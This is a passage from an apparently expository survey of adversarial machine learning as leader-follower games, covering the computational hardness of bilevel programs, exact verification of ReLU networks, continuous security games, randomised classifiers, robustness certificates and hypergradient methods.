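All the exact methods so far eliminate the attacker's optimisation problem by listing the possible replies, finding a formula for the best one, or taking the dual in a zero-sum game. To be sure of a fast solution, the defender also needs the remaining problem to be convex, or equivalent to a convex one, as in the squared-loss game. Small changes to a game can remove these properties.

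### Linear payoffs are not enough

Jeroslow proved in 1985 that bilevel programs are NP-hard even in the simplest case, where both players have linear objectives and linear constraints. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (Sugishita and Carvalho, 2025) reviews this result and later ones, including a proof by Hansen and colleagues that the problem stays NP-hard when the game is zero-sum.

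This is consistent with the zero-sum games that reduce to convex quadratic programs. In the feature-deletion game, the attacker can delete any $K$ features, whatever the filter, whereas in a general linear bilevel program the defender's decision can also restrict the attacker's options. For example, suppose the defender picks $x$ between 0 and 1, and the attacker then picks the largest $y$ with $y \le x$ and $y \le 1-x$. The attacker's best reply is $\min(x, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 0.5 at $x=0.5$ and falls back to 0 at $x=1$. A defender who wants $y$ to be small therefore has two best choices, 0 and 1, with worse ones between them.

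With several such tents, the defender is in effect making yes-or-no choices, and this is enough to encode a standard NP-complete problem called 3-SAT. The problem gives a list of clauses, such as "A or not B or C", and asks whether they can all be true at once. Give each statement a variable $x_i$ between 0 and 1, and turn the clause into the linear constraint

$$x_A + (1-x_B) + x_C \ge 1.$$

The defender minimises the sum of the tents, $\sum_i \min(x_i, 1-x_i)$, subject to all these constraints. The sum is zero only if every $x_i$ is 0 or 1, and the constraints then guarantee that every clause is true. So the defender can reach zero exactly when the clauses can all be true together. A fast algorithm for all zero-sum linear bilevel programs would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

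Sugishita and Carvalho prove that the problem is still NP-complete even when the defender chooses only a single number between 0 and 1. In their proof, the follower's linear program extracts the digits of that number in base 3, so one number can encode many yes-or-no choices. They also show that the pessimistic version is NP-hard.

Simplifying the attacker's side helps. At a best reply, some of the attacker's constraints hold with equality and the rest are slack. The defender can solve one linear program for each possible pattern of tight and slack constraints and keep the best answer. Three constraints allow at most eight patterns, but 100 allow more than $10^{30}$. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of attacker constraints or the number of attacker variables is fixed. But an attacker who can alter every feature of every email has far too many variables for this to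 be practical.

### Words come whole

The duality method can fail because an email either contains a word or doesn't. Suppose a spammer has a budget of 10 units for deleting words. Three words add 9, 5 and 5 to the email's spam score, and deleting them uses 6, 5 and 5 units of the budget. The best attack deletes the second and third words and lowers the score by 10. If the spammer could delete fractions of words, the best attack would delete the first word and four fifths of another, and lower the score by 13.

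The dual gives 13, so the defender would prepare for an impossible attack, as with the half-deleted links earlier. The quadratic program for feature deletion avoided this because every deletion counted equally toward the attacker's limit. When deletions count unequally, finding the best feasible attack is a knapsack problem, which is NP-hard in general.

The defender's problem can be harder still. To prove that some message gets past a given filter, one can produce the message and run the filter. NP is the class of problems where a yes answer has a short proof of this kind. The defender, however, needs to know whether there is a filter that no message gets past. Producing the filter does not prove this, because someone still has to rule out every message. Problems that ask whether there is a decision to which no reply succeeds belong to a class called $\Sigma_2^p$, one level above NP, which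 most complexity theorists believe contains strictly harder problems. Even a defender who could instantly find the best attack on any filter might still have to search through an enormous number of filters.

Jeroslow showed that linear bilevel programs with binary variables are $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, meaning they are among the hardest problems in the class $\Sigma_2^p$. Sugishita and Carvalho (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Bilevel Integer Linear Programming*, prove the same for variables that can take any integer value, a question they describe as open for more than 40 years. Both results hold even if the game is zero-sum and every coefficient is −1, 0 or 1.

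The table summarises their results for the question "Can the defender achieve at least this payoff?" Here "few" means a number fixed in advance.

| Type of variable | Many for both players | Few for the defender | Few for the attacker | Few for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | NP-complete | NP-complete | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Yes or no | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete | between NP and $\Sigma_2^p$ | NP-complete | polynomial time |
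| Whole number | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete | NP-complete | polynomial time |

### Limits on continuous features

Limits on feature values complicate the solution even when features can take fractional values. The insurance customer from the squared-loss game had a feature value of 1, a true cost of 0.4, a target of 0, and a penalty factor of 1 for changing the data. A customer who can report anything reports $1/(1+w^2)$. If the insurer rejects values below 0.5, the report stays the same for positive weights up to 1, and the prediction is $w/(1+w^2)$. For larger weights, the customer reports 0.5 and the prediction is $w/2$. The two formulas meet in a kink at $w=1$. Without the limit, $w=0.5$ and $w=2$ were both optimal, but $w=2$ now predicts 1 instead of 0.4, so it is no longer optimal.

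With two formulas, the insurer could solve one problem for each. But if a customer has 13 features, each feature may be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or somewhere in between, which gives up to $3^{13}$, or about 1.6 million, patterns for one customer. The customer's reply to a given $w$ is still easy to find, because it solves a convex quadratic program, but the insurer's problem is hard because no single smooth formula describes the reply for every $w$.

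The squared-loss solution also relies on the S-lemma, which Wang and colleagues state for a quadratic function $f$ and one quadratic constraint $h=0$. A small example shows that it can fail with two constraints. Let

$$f = (1+u)(1+v), \qquad h_1 = u^2-1, \qquad h_2 = v^2-1.$$

If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both zero, $u$ and $v$ are each 1 or −1, so $f$ is either 0 or 4 and never negative. If the lemma extended to this case, there would be numbers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for which $f + \lambda_1 h_1 + \lambda_2 h_2$ is non-negative everywhere. Compare two points:

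| $(u, v)$ | $f$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.366,\,-1.366)$ | −0.5 | −0.866 | 0.866 |
| $(-1.366,\,0.366)$ | −0.5 | 0.866 | −0.866 |

Averaging the two rows cancels $h_1$ and $h_2$, so the combined function averages −0.5 for any $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. It must therefore be negative at one of the points.

A semidefinite program built in this way still has a solution, but its value is only a bound on the true minimum. Here the bound is −0.5 and the minimum is 0. The lemma's failure does not prove that every problem with two constraints is hard, since another method may work. But the constraint $u^2=1$ represents a yes-or-no choice, and minimising a quadratic function over many such choices is NP-hard.

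### Replies that jump

A game can also be difficult to solve because the attacker's reply changes abruptly. Suppose the attacker picks $b$ between −1 and 1 to maximise $ab$, and the defender picks $a$ to maximise $-a^2-b$. The attacker plays $b=1$ if $a$ is positive and $b=-1$ if $a$ is negative. At $a=0$, every $b$ is equally good for the attacker.

The defender's payoff is $1-a^2$ for negative $a$ and $-1-a^2$ for positive $a$, so it drops by 2 at zero. Under the optimistic rule, the attacker plays −1 at $a=0$ and the defender gets 1, the best possible payoff. Under the pessimistic rule, the attacker plays 1 there and the defender gets −1. The defender can then get as close to 1 as desired, for example 0.9999 with $a=-0.01$, but can never reach it.

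The attacker's problem is simple, but the best reply jumps from −1 to 1 when $a$ changes from negative to positive. A small penalty in the attacker's objective removes the jump. If the attacker maximises $ab - 0.05b^2$, the best reply is $10a$, cut off at −1 and 1, which is unique and changes continuously with $a$. The defender's best choice is then $a=-0.1$, with a payoff of 0.99 under either tie rule. The defender's payoff is still not concave, because it falls steeply between −0.1 and 0.1 and more gently just above 0.1.

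In *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*, Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2024) study the defender's loss as a function of its own decision, with the attacker's best reply already substituted. They show that this function can be almost anything, even if both players' objectives are infinitely smooth. Under the optimistic rule, it can be any function that takes the lower value wherever it jumps, subject to a technical condition on where it is finite. One example is the Cantor staircase, which climbs although its slope is zero almost everywhere, so a gradient method would have no slope to follow.

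Restricting the players to polynomial objectives rules out the Cantor staircase but not jumps. Making the attacker's problem convex doesn't help much either. Bolte and colleagues prove that any function made of finitely many polynomial pieces can still arise, with any number of jumps between the pieces. Strong convexity, which requires the attacker's objective to curve upward at no less than some fixed rate, helps more. If the attacker is also free to choose any reply, the best reply is unique and varies smoothly with the defender's decision. Adding a squared-distance penalty to a convex objective makes it strongly convex.

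Bolte and colleagues also prove that polynomial bilevel programs are $\Sigma_2^p$-hard, even with polynomials of degree five and an attacker who picks numbers between 0 and 1. They start from the problem of deciding whether an interval contains a whole number that no selection from a given list of whole numbers adds up to. For the list 1, 2, 5 and the interval from 3 to 4, the answer is yes, because no selection adds up to 4. In the corresponding game, the defender names a number, the attacker tries to build it from the list, and the defender gains if the attacker fails. The proof uses the optimistic rule and a non-convex attacker problem, so it does not cover pessimistic games or games with a convex attacker problem.

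### Training against the least helpful reply

A spammer with several equally good replies has no reason to choose the one that suits the filter. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses the pessimistic rule. Its attacker generates new emails, rather than editing existing ones, by choosing how often each word appears. A smooth function converts these frequencies and a fixed set of random numbers into features close to 0 or 1. The model does not penalise the attacker for unusual emails, and the attacker's problem is not convex.

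Write $\theta$ for the attacker's settings, $f$ for the attacker's loss and $F$ for the defender's. The defender solves

$$\min_w \; \max_{\theta \in S(w)} F(w,\theta),$$

where $S(w)$ is the set of the attacker's best replies to $w$. Benfield and colleagues derive conditions that an optimum must satisfy under certain technical assumptions. They then search numerically for values of $w$, $\theta$ and $\zeta$ for which

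$$\nabla_w F = 0, \qquad \nabla_\theta F - \zeta^2\,\nabla_\theta f = 0, \qquad \nabla_\theta f = 0.$$

A solution of these equations may not be optimal, even locally. It also does not show whether the attacker is breaking ties against the defender, as the pessimistic rule requires, or in its favour. Since $\nabla_\theta f$ is zero, the middle equation reduces to $\nabla_\theta F = 0$, and the optimistic rule would lead to the same three conditions.

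The experiments used 68,338 emails from the TREC spam collections and about 3.2 million Amazon reviews of phones and accessories, some of them fake. Benfield and colleagues trained each classifier on the earliest 2,000 items, using the 1,000 most common words, and tested it on later items year by year. They varied the amount of attacker-generated data from 5% to 25% of the spam or fake reviews in the training set.

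On emails up to 2001, the new classifier brought no improvement and was usually worse. From 2003 on, it beat Brückner and Scheffer's method every year for at least one of the amounts tested. On the reviews, Brückner and Scheffer's method did better from 2004 to 2006. The new classifier matched or beat it from 2007 on for at least one amount, and beat it for every amount from 2012 to 2014. The best amount was usually 5% or 7.5%, but a defender training a filter today cannot use next year's emails to choose between them.

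The results also depended strongly on the word frequencies from which the search started. Copying these from a sample of the training data worked most reliably. An attacker who fully optimized in this model would drop every word that raises the spam score and include every word that lowers it, producing emails that look nothing like real spam. Strictly speaking, this attacker has no best reply, because the smooth curve only approaches 0 and 1 and the attacker can always improve slightly. The classifier's good results may therefore come more from a search that stops near realistic emails than from solving the game.

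### Attacking a neural network exactly

If the defender's model is a neural network, even the attacker's half of the game is hard to solve exactly. Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that, for these networks, deciding whether any input within given linear limits produces an output within given linear limits is NP-complete. A companion paper, *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), includes adversarial robustness among the properties that can be written in this form.

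The proof uses 3-SAT again. If $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ are each 0 or 1, the expression

$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A single ReLU can therefore check a clause, and the sum over $n$ clauses is $n$ only if all of them are true. To rule out fractional inputs, one can subtract the tent $\min(x, 1-x)$ for each input, which also takes only one ReLU. (Katz and colleagues use a similar device that allows a small tolerance.) An attacker who can move each input by up to 0.5 from a starting value of 0.5 can then reach a score of $n$ exactly when the clauses can all be true. An algorithm that always found the best attack quickly would solve 3-SAT.

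Real networks may be easier than these specially built ones. Katz and colleagues tested their solver, Reluplex, on networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs. Each ReLU is either on or off, so there are up to $2^{300}$ combinations. Reluplex first solves the linear part of the problem and considers the two states of a ReLU separately only when necessary. In practice, it never had to do this for most of the ReLUs at once.

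Reluplex's running time still depended heavily on the question. For one input, it took 6 seconds to prove that no attack within a distance of 0.01 would work, and about four hours to prove the same for a distance of 0.1. For another input, it found an attack within 0.05 in 24 seconds, but took about 10 minutes to prove that none existed within 0.025. These times date from 2017, so they are a better guide to how the work grows with distance than to what is feasible today. They also cover only checking a finished network. To solve the whole game, the defender would have to find the network on which the best attack does the least damage.

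### Are only quadratic programs tractable?

Exact solutions need special structure, but convexity, a short list of possible replies or a suitable dual matters more than whether the objective is quadratic. Linear and second-order cone programs solve some of these games exactly, and mixed-integer programs solve others, though sometimes slowly. The game against several types of robber is a quadratic program with some binary variables, but it is NP-hard.

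The hardness results are weaker than they may sound. Wang and colleagues describe prediction games as generally intractable and cite Jeroslow's theorem that bilevel programs are NP-hard. The theorem implies that no fast algorithm solves every linear bilevel program unless P equals NP, but a particular family of bilevel programs may still be easy. The squared-loss game, for example, is a bilevel program that a solver can finish in under a second. Proving that the prediction game with logistic losses is NP-hard would require encoding a problem such as 3-SAT in the emails, labels and costs of that game, which none of the proofs described here does.

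A particular game may be easy to solve even if it belongs to an NP-hard family. A defender who runs a mixed-integer solver for an hour may get a proven optimum. If the solver runs out of time, it can usually still return the best solution it has found and a bound on how much better any other could be.

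## What is lost when decisions are continuous and high-dimensional?

When a game has a short list of targets, the defender can examine every possible strike, draw a plan at random from a finite set, and calculate exactly how well the plan does. None of these methods carries over directly when the defender picks a model's weights and the attacker picks changes to thousands of features. The attacker can also combine many tiny changes into a large one, which is not possible when striking a single target.

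### Listing the options

Naveiro and Ríos Insua test their method on a model that predicts wine quality from 11 features, so the defender chooses 11 weights. If the defender considers only ten values for each weight, there are $10^{11}$ possible defences, and checking them all at one per millisecond would take about three years. With a hundred values for each weight, the number rises to $10^{22}$.

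In general, a grid with spacing $h$ over a range of length $R$ has about $(R/h)^d$ points in $d$ dimensions. Suppose the defender's payoff changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance that the weights move. Every choice of weights lies within $h\sqrt d/2$ of some grid point, so to be sure of coming within $\varepsilon$ of the best payoff, the defender needs about

$$\left(\frac{R\,L\sqrt d}{2\varepsilon}\right)^{d}$$

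points. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies this number by $2^d$, which is 2,048 for 11 weights and about $10^{301}$ for 1,000. If the payoff can jump, as it does when the attacker's best reply jumps, no spacing is fine enough to guarantee anything.

The attacker's decision is larger. In the wine experiment, the attacker chooses 11 numbers for each of 3,263 training examples, or 35,893 in total. But the problem splits into a separate one for each wine, as it did for each email, and the squared-loss formula gives the attacker's reply in each. This kind of structure lets the squared-loss methods handle thousands of features, whereas methods that list the options fail in high dimensions.

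*Finding mixed-strategy equilibria of continuous-action games without gradients using randomized policy networks* (2022) describes discretising as the typical approach to continuous games. The resulting grid grows quickly and can also give the wrong answer. Suppose a defender guards a fence one kilometre long and plans only for intruders who cross at multiples of 100 metres. Sensors at those 11 points, each with a range of 40 metres, catch every intruder in the plan. But an intruder who crosses midway between two sensors is 50 metres from each, so neither detects the crossing.

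### Guards in a forest

Security games played over an area are an intermediate case between airport security and spam filtering, because a guard can stand in infinitely many places but each position takes only two numbers to describe. Letting guards stand away from the targets can even help the defender. Gan, An and colleagues (2017) point out in *Security games on a plane* that a guard may be more useful between two targets than at either of them.

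*Policy Learning for Continuous Space Security Games Using Neural Networks* (Kamra, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) studies a game set in a circular forest. Lumberjacks walk straight in from the edge, stop, cut the trees around them and leave the way they came. A guard close enough to a lumberjack's path ambushes the lumberjack, who loses his wood and incurs a penalty. The game is zero-sum, so the defender's best mixed commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy.

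Even on a coarse grid of 360 cells, eight guards have about $2.8\times10^{20}$ joint positions. In the airport game, one probability per target replaced trillions of guard assignments. That doesn't work here because two guards beside the same path protect it no better than one, so the chance of an ambush depends on the combination of guard positions.

Kamra and colleagues therefore describe each guard's position by a bell-shaped distribution with an adjustable centre and spread, instead of listing positions. Their algorithm, OptGradFP, repeatedly draws positions for both players, plays the game, and shifts each player's distributions toward positions that did well against the opponent's past play. The best attack they found against the resulting patrols earned 398 on average. It earned 481 when the algorithm kept no record of past play, and about 600 or more against two older methods that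 also kept no such record. Computing a plan for one forest took over three hours. Training a neural network on 1,000 forests took a week, after which it could plan for a new forest in about 90 milliseconds. On all ten test forests, the attacker earned more against these quick plans than against plans computed from scratch, by 2% to 42%.

In *DeepFP for Finding Nash Equilibrium in Continuous Action Spaces*, Kamra, Gupta and colleagues (2019) compared two such methods, OptGradFP and their new DeepFP, with a discretised linear program. For the linear program, they divided the forest into 1,440 cells and estimated the payoff for each pair of cells, one for a single guard and one for a single lumberjack. This required about two million estimates, from which the linear program found the best probabilities for the grid. The linear program generally left the attacker the least to gain, followed by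 DeepFP and then OptGradFP. However, DeepFP beat the linear program on one forest because the grid is an approximation.

With two guards and two lumberjacks, the table would need more than four trillion entries, or about one trillion if the players on each side are interchangeable, so Kamra and colleagues could run only the two approximate methods, DeepFP and OptGradFP. On a forest with a dense arch of trees, DeepFP held the attacker to a payoff of about 135, compared with 187 for OptGradFP, and took about 40 minutes instead of 23 hours. The comparison with a near-exact answer therefore exists only for one guard against one lumberjack, and for larger games the approximate methods can be compared only with each other.

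The most recent successor, *DiffNash* (Wang, Satish and colleagues, 2026), shows how large the remaining error can be. It represents each player's strategy with a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into samples step by step. In the paper's tests, the earlier methods often crowded the guards into narrow rings or a single patch of trees. DiffNash reduced the Nash gap, the total that the two players could still gain by switching to their best replies, by an average of 36% compared with the strongest earlier method.

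The gap was still wide, though. In the easiest case, with one guard, the attacker's best reply earned 97 and the gap was 80, so the best defence against the learned attacker would have held it to about 17. The value of the game could therefore lie anywhere between 17 and 97. On one of the two forests with five guards, the gap was 528 for DiffNash and 566 for DeepFP, a difference well within the margins of error.

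### Randomising over models

With continuous weights, a mixed strategy is a distribution over infinitely many models rather than over a finite list of plans. In practice, a defender might train a few models and pick one at random for each input.

Randomizing between even two models can help the defender. Suppose classifiers A and B both label an image correctly, and the attacker can fool either one with a small change, but no single change fools both. A defender who always uses the same classifier scores 0 under attack. If the defender instead chooses between them with a fair coin toss after the attacker has changed the image, the expected score is 0.5. If the defender uses A with probability $p$, the expected score is the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$.

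As in the 2-by-2 game, this works only if the attacker doesn't know the result of the toss. *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) calls such an attacker an oblivious adversary. If the defender tosses the coin once and deploys whichever option it selects, the score is 0 again.

On other images, one change may fool both models, or only one model may be vulnerable. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the models' error rates under attack, and let $s$ be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either model but not both at once. An even draw then has an error rate of

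$$\frac{\eta_1+\eta_2-s}{2}.$$

An even draw between the two models has a lower error rate than either model alone exactly when $s$ is greater than the difference between $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$, a condition given in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023). For example, if the models' error rates are 50% and 40% and $s$ is 30%, an even draw has an error rate of 30%. The paper also proves that the defender should either draw evenly or always use one model, and it notes that Vorobeychik and Li found a similar pattern for attackers who try to copy a classifier.

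A random draw between two models may beat both and still lose to some third model. If there are only two labels and the attacker can make any change within a fixed limit without penalty, then for any randomised classifier, some fixed classifier does at least as well. (This argument and the example with three labels below are not taken from any of these papers.) Let $m(x)$ be the probability that a randomised filter calls email $x$ spam. For each threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, define a fixed filter that calls $x$ spam when $m(x)$ is above $t$. If the lowest value of $m$ a spammer can reach is 0.3, the email gets past the randomised filter 70% of the time. It also gets past 70% of the fixed filters, those with $t$ of at least 0.3. The same reasoning applies to legitimate emails. The fixed filters therefore have the same average error rate as the randomised one, so at least one of them is as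 good or better. But that filter may not belong to the family of models the defender can train.

With three labels, randomising can beat every fixed classifier. Take three images with different labels, and suppose the attacker can turn any two of them into the same picture, but not all three. A fixed classifier has to give each shared picture one label, so it can classify at most one of the three images correctly under attack, and its score is at most one third. A classifier that tosses a coin to choose between the two possible labels of each shared picture scores one half.

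Penalties for the attacker can also make randomising worthwhile. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) study a game with two labels in which the attacker incurs a penalty $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, for every example it changes. They prove that the game has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, and that a defender can improve on any fixed classifier by mixing it with a second one, the best response to the optimal attack on the first. The weight on the first must be above both $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$.

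For example, let the attacker's penalty $\lambda$ be 0.2 and the weight on the first classifier 0.9. If the defender uses only the first classifier, a successful attack is worth $1-0.2=0.8$ to the attacker. Against the mixture, the same attack works 90% of the time and is worth $0.9-0.2=0.7$. An attack aimed at the second classifier works 10% of the time, so its expected gain of 0.1 is less than the penalty. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the weight on the first classifier has to approach 1, and the advantage guaranteed by the theorem disappears. Pinot and colleagues prove a similar result for an attacker whose penalty depends on the size of the change.

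Earlier work leaves open whether the game has an equilibrium when both players randomise. In *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, Gao, Liu and Yu (2022) list later papers that prove one exists when the players choose from suitable sets of distributions. They object that defenders in practice train one network with a fixed structure, and prove that the Stackelberg game has an equilibrium in that case too, which means there is a best network to commit to, though the defender still has to find it.

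A defender can sometimes remove the randomness afterward. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) considers classifiers that add random noise to each input. The defender fixes several noise samples in advance and takes a majority vote of the classifier's answers under them. The paper proves that with enough samples, the vote's loss under attack is closely related to that of the randomised classifier. The vote works well when an attack fools the noisy classifier only occasionally, but it can't reproduce the 0.5 from the coin toss, where every attack works half the time.

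### Checking the defence

With one guard and two targets, two short calculations gave the defender's exact loss. In a continuous game, finding the attacker's best reply requires a search, which may miss it. The defender's payoff against the attack the search finds is therefore only an upper bound on the payoff against the best reply.

The quality of that bound depends on the search. To evaluate OptGradFP, Kamra and colleagues tried 25 random attacks and kept the best one. An attack by eight lumberjacks has 16 coordinates, so 25 attempts cover very little of the space. They searched more thoroughly when evaluating DeepFP, repeatedly keeping the 10 best attacks out of 50 and making slightly altered copies of them, over 150,000 to 300,000 simulated games. Wang and colleagues used a similar search for DiffNash and acknowledge they can't compute the best reply exactly.

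An experiment by Pinot and colleagues shows how a weak search for attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. They tested a mixture of two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, against an attacker who could change each colour value by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The defender used a classifier trained on attacked images with probability 0.8 and a second classifier with probability 0.2. The mixture scored 0.55 under an attack designed for it, compared with 0.42 for a single classifier trained on attacked images.

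Simple arithmetic (not in the paper) suggests that the true score is lower. Suppose the first classifier in the mixture is as vulnerable as the single one. An attacker who ignores the second classifier can then reduce the first one's accuracy to 0.42. Even if the second classifier labels every attacked image correctly, the mixture scores only

$$0.8\times0.42 + 0.2\times1 = 0.536.$$

The mixture scored higher than this under the attack designed for it, so that attack can't have found the best reply. If attacks could always defeat the second classifier as well, the score would be $0.8\times0.42=0.336$, worse than the single classifier's. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that mixing helped. The result on two classifiers above also implies that at least one of the alternatives, an even draw or the better single model, always does at least as well under attack as an 80/20 draw.

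Many published defences have had this problem. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) reports that stronger attacks eventually showed that most earlier defences offered only limited protection. Pinot and colleagues also say their own method has no certified accuracy.

A certificate is a proof that no allowed change to an image can make the model's answer wrong. The share of test images with a certificate is a lower bound on accuracy under attack. If attacks succeed on 45 of 100 test images and the defender has certificates for 30, the true accuracy under attack on all 100 is between 30% and 55%.

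Exact solvers such as Reluplex can produce certificates, but the number of on-off patterns in a network limits them. A much quicker proof starts with the most that each layer can stretch a change to its input. Gao and colleagues show that the product of these factors limits how far the whole network can stretch a change. The resulting guarantee can be very weak. If ten layers can each double the length of a change, the limit is a factor of 1,024. A spam filter that scores an email 2 points above its threshold would then be guaranteed to keep its decision only for changes shorter than about 0.002. The true safe distance may be much greater, because the layers may not all stretch the same change by their maximum.

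Adding noise can give a stronger certificate for large networks. Pinot and colleagues cite several papers that prove this in some cases, including one by Cohen and colleagues from 2019. The defender runs the network on many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 in each colour value and the network is right on 90% of the copies. In the worst case, the other 10% lie beyond a flat boundary 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.32, from the image. No change shorter than 0.32 can therefore make a wrong answer the most common one.

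This method only needs to run the network, not analyse its weights, so it can handle networks far too large for an exact solver. But every prediction takes many runs, and the certificate applies to the vote instead of the original network. The defender also has to estimate the 90% from a sample, so the certificate holds only with high probability.

### Small changes that add up

A strike on the terminal does no damage at the depot. An attacker who alters data, however, can change every feature at once. Consider a linear model with 10,000 features, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. If the attacker changes every feature by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by

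$$10{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 10.$$

If each feature is normally 1 or −1, independently of the others, a typical score has a magnitude of about 10, and a 1% change to each feature can cancel it. With 100 features and the same weights, a typical score has a magnitude of about 1, and the same attack moves it by only 0.1. The attack's effect grows in proportion to the number of features, while the typical score grows only with the square root of that number.

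How far the attacker can lower the model's score depends on how the game measures a change. The table shows the largest possible fall in the score for the model with 10,000 features when the attacker's limit is 0.01 under each measure.

| What the limit of 0.01 applies to | Largest fall in the score |
|---|---|
| The change to each feature | 10 |
| The straight-line length of the whole change | 0.1 |
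| The sum of the changes to all features | 0.001 |

Changing every feature by 0.01 produces a total change of length 1, which is 100 times the limit in the second row. With $n$ features, limiting the change to each feature allows a total change up to $\sqrt n$ times as long as applying the same limit to the total length. The same factor appears in Gao and colleagues' bound for neural networks when they measure changes feature by feature.

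The defender can calculate these worst cases exactly for a linear model, but for a neural network the choice of measure makes results hard to compare. Pinot and colleagues tried to match two kinds of attacker by giving their sets of allowed changes equal volume. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 colour values, they paired a limit of about 0.031 on the change to each value with a limit of 0.8 on the Euclidean length of the whole change. But changing every value by 0.031 gives a length of about 1.7. The attacker with the per-value limit is therefore about twice as strong as the other against a linear model that weights all values equally, and about 25 times weaker against one that relies on a single value.

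The certificate from noisy copies has the same limitation. It covered changes up to a length of 0.32. If the attacker changes all 3,072 values equally, that covers only about 0.006 per value, less than a fifth of the 0.031 in the attack experiment.

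## What do gradient methods compute when no exact solution is available?

A defender who can neither list the attacker's replies nor reduce the game to a convex program can still improve a model gradually. At each step, the defender works out which small change to the model would raise the defender's payoff, then makes that change. But the attacker's reply changes with the model, so to find the slope of this payoff, the defender must know how the solution to the attacker's optimisation problem changes.

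### The hypergradient

As before, $a$ is the defender's decision, $b$ the attacker's, and $b^*(a)$ the attacker's best reply. By the chain rule, the slope of the defender's payoff is

$$\frac{d}{da}\,u_D\big(a,b^*(a)\big) = \partial_a u_D + \partial_b u_D\,\frac{db^*}{da}.$$

This is the hypergradient. The first term is the effect of changing $a$ while the attacker's decision stays fixed, and the second is the effect through the attacker's reply. If the defender chooses $n$ numbers and the attacker chooses $m$, then $db^*/da$ is an $m \times n$ matrix of derivatives.

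In the one-dimensional game from Naveiro and Ríos Insua, the attacker maximises $-3(b-a)^2$ by setting $b=a$, and the defender maximises $-(7a+b^2)$. Here $db^*/da = 1$, so the hypergradient is $-7-2a$. It is zero at the equilibrium, $a=-3.5$, where the defender gets 12.25. A defender who used only the first term would compute a slope of $-7$ everywhere and keep lowering $a$, and at $a=-20$ the defender's payoff would be $-260$.

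In a zero-sum game, the second term vanishes if the attacker can move freely in every direction. The attacker's payoff then has zero gradient in $b$ at the best reply, and the defender's payoff is its negative, so $\partial_b u_D$ is also zero there. The defender therefore needs only the best reply to compute its gradient, while in a general-sum game it also needs the best reply's derivative.

### Simulating the attacker

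Naveiro and Ríos Insua replace the best reply with a simulation. The simulated attacker starts at $b_0=0$ and takes $T$ steps uphill:

$$b_t = b_{t-1} + \eta\,\partial_b u_A(a,b_{t-1}).$$

The step size is $\eta$, and $b_T$ replaces $b^*(a)$. Every step is differentiable, so the defender can differentiate the whole simulation. Naveiro and Ríos Insua adapted two ways of doing this from research on hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training a model.

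The forward method updates the derivative $D_t = db_t/da$ alongside the attacker's decision. It starts with $D_0=0$ and computes

$$D_t = D_{t-1} + \eta\,\big(\partial_a\partial_b u_A + \partial_b^2 u_A\,D_{t-1}\big),$$

with the second derivatives taken at $b_{t-1}$. After the last step, the hypergradient of the simulation is $\partial_a u_D + \partial_b u_D\,D_T$.

The backward method first runs the simulation and stores every $b_t$. It then sets $\lambda_T = \partial_b u_D$, the sensitivity of the defender's payoff to the attacker's final position, and works back through the steps. At each one, it adds $\eta\,\lambda_t\,\partial_a\partial_b u_A$ to the hypergradient and computes the sensitivity to the previous position:

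$$\lambda_{t-1} = \lambda_t\,\big(I + \eta\,\partial_b^2 u_A\big).$$

In the small game with $\eta=0.1$, each step takes the attacker 60% of the remaining distance to $a$. If $a=-1$, two steps take the attacker to $-0.6$ and then $-0.84$. The forward method gives $D_1=0.6$ and $D_2=0.84$, so the hypergradient is $-7 + 1.68\times0.84 = -5.59$. The backward method starts with $\lambda_2=1.68$. The last step contributes $0.6\times1.68=1.008$, the sensitivity falls to $0.4\times1.68=0.672$, and the first step contributes $0.6\times0.672=0.403$. Adding both contributions to $-7$ again gives $-5.59$. Both methods differentiate the two-step simulation exactly, but the true hypergradient at $a=-1$ is $-5$.

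The methods differ in running time and memory. If evaluating the payoffs takes time $\tau$, the backward method takes time proportional to $T\tau$, however many numbers the players choose, but it must store all $T$ attacker positions. Naveiro and Ríos Insua report that the forward method takes time proportional to $mT\tau$ and stores only one attacker position. In their tests, where both players had the same number of dimensions, the forward method's running time grew in proportion to that number, while the backward method's stayed roughly constant.

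Both figures for the forward method need corrections that are not in the paper. The memory estimate omits the table $D_t$, which has $m\times n$ entries. The time estimate is for a solver that computes the whole matrix $\partial_b^2 u_A$, but the update uses only that matrix multiplied by the $n$ columns of $D_{t-1}$. Automatic differentiation software can compute each of these $n$ products in about the time of one payoff evaluation, without building the matrix. The forward method's time is then proportional to $nT\tau$, which is much lower than the paper's estimate when the defender chooses few numbers and the attacker many.

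The published backward algorithm also contains a slip. It evaluates the second derivatives at $b_t$ instead of $b_{t-1}$ when it works back through step $t$. This makes no difference in the small game, where the second derivatives are constant, and little difference elsewhere if the steps are small.

### When the simulation reaches the best reply

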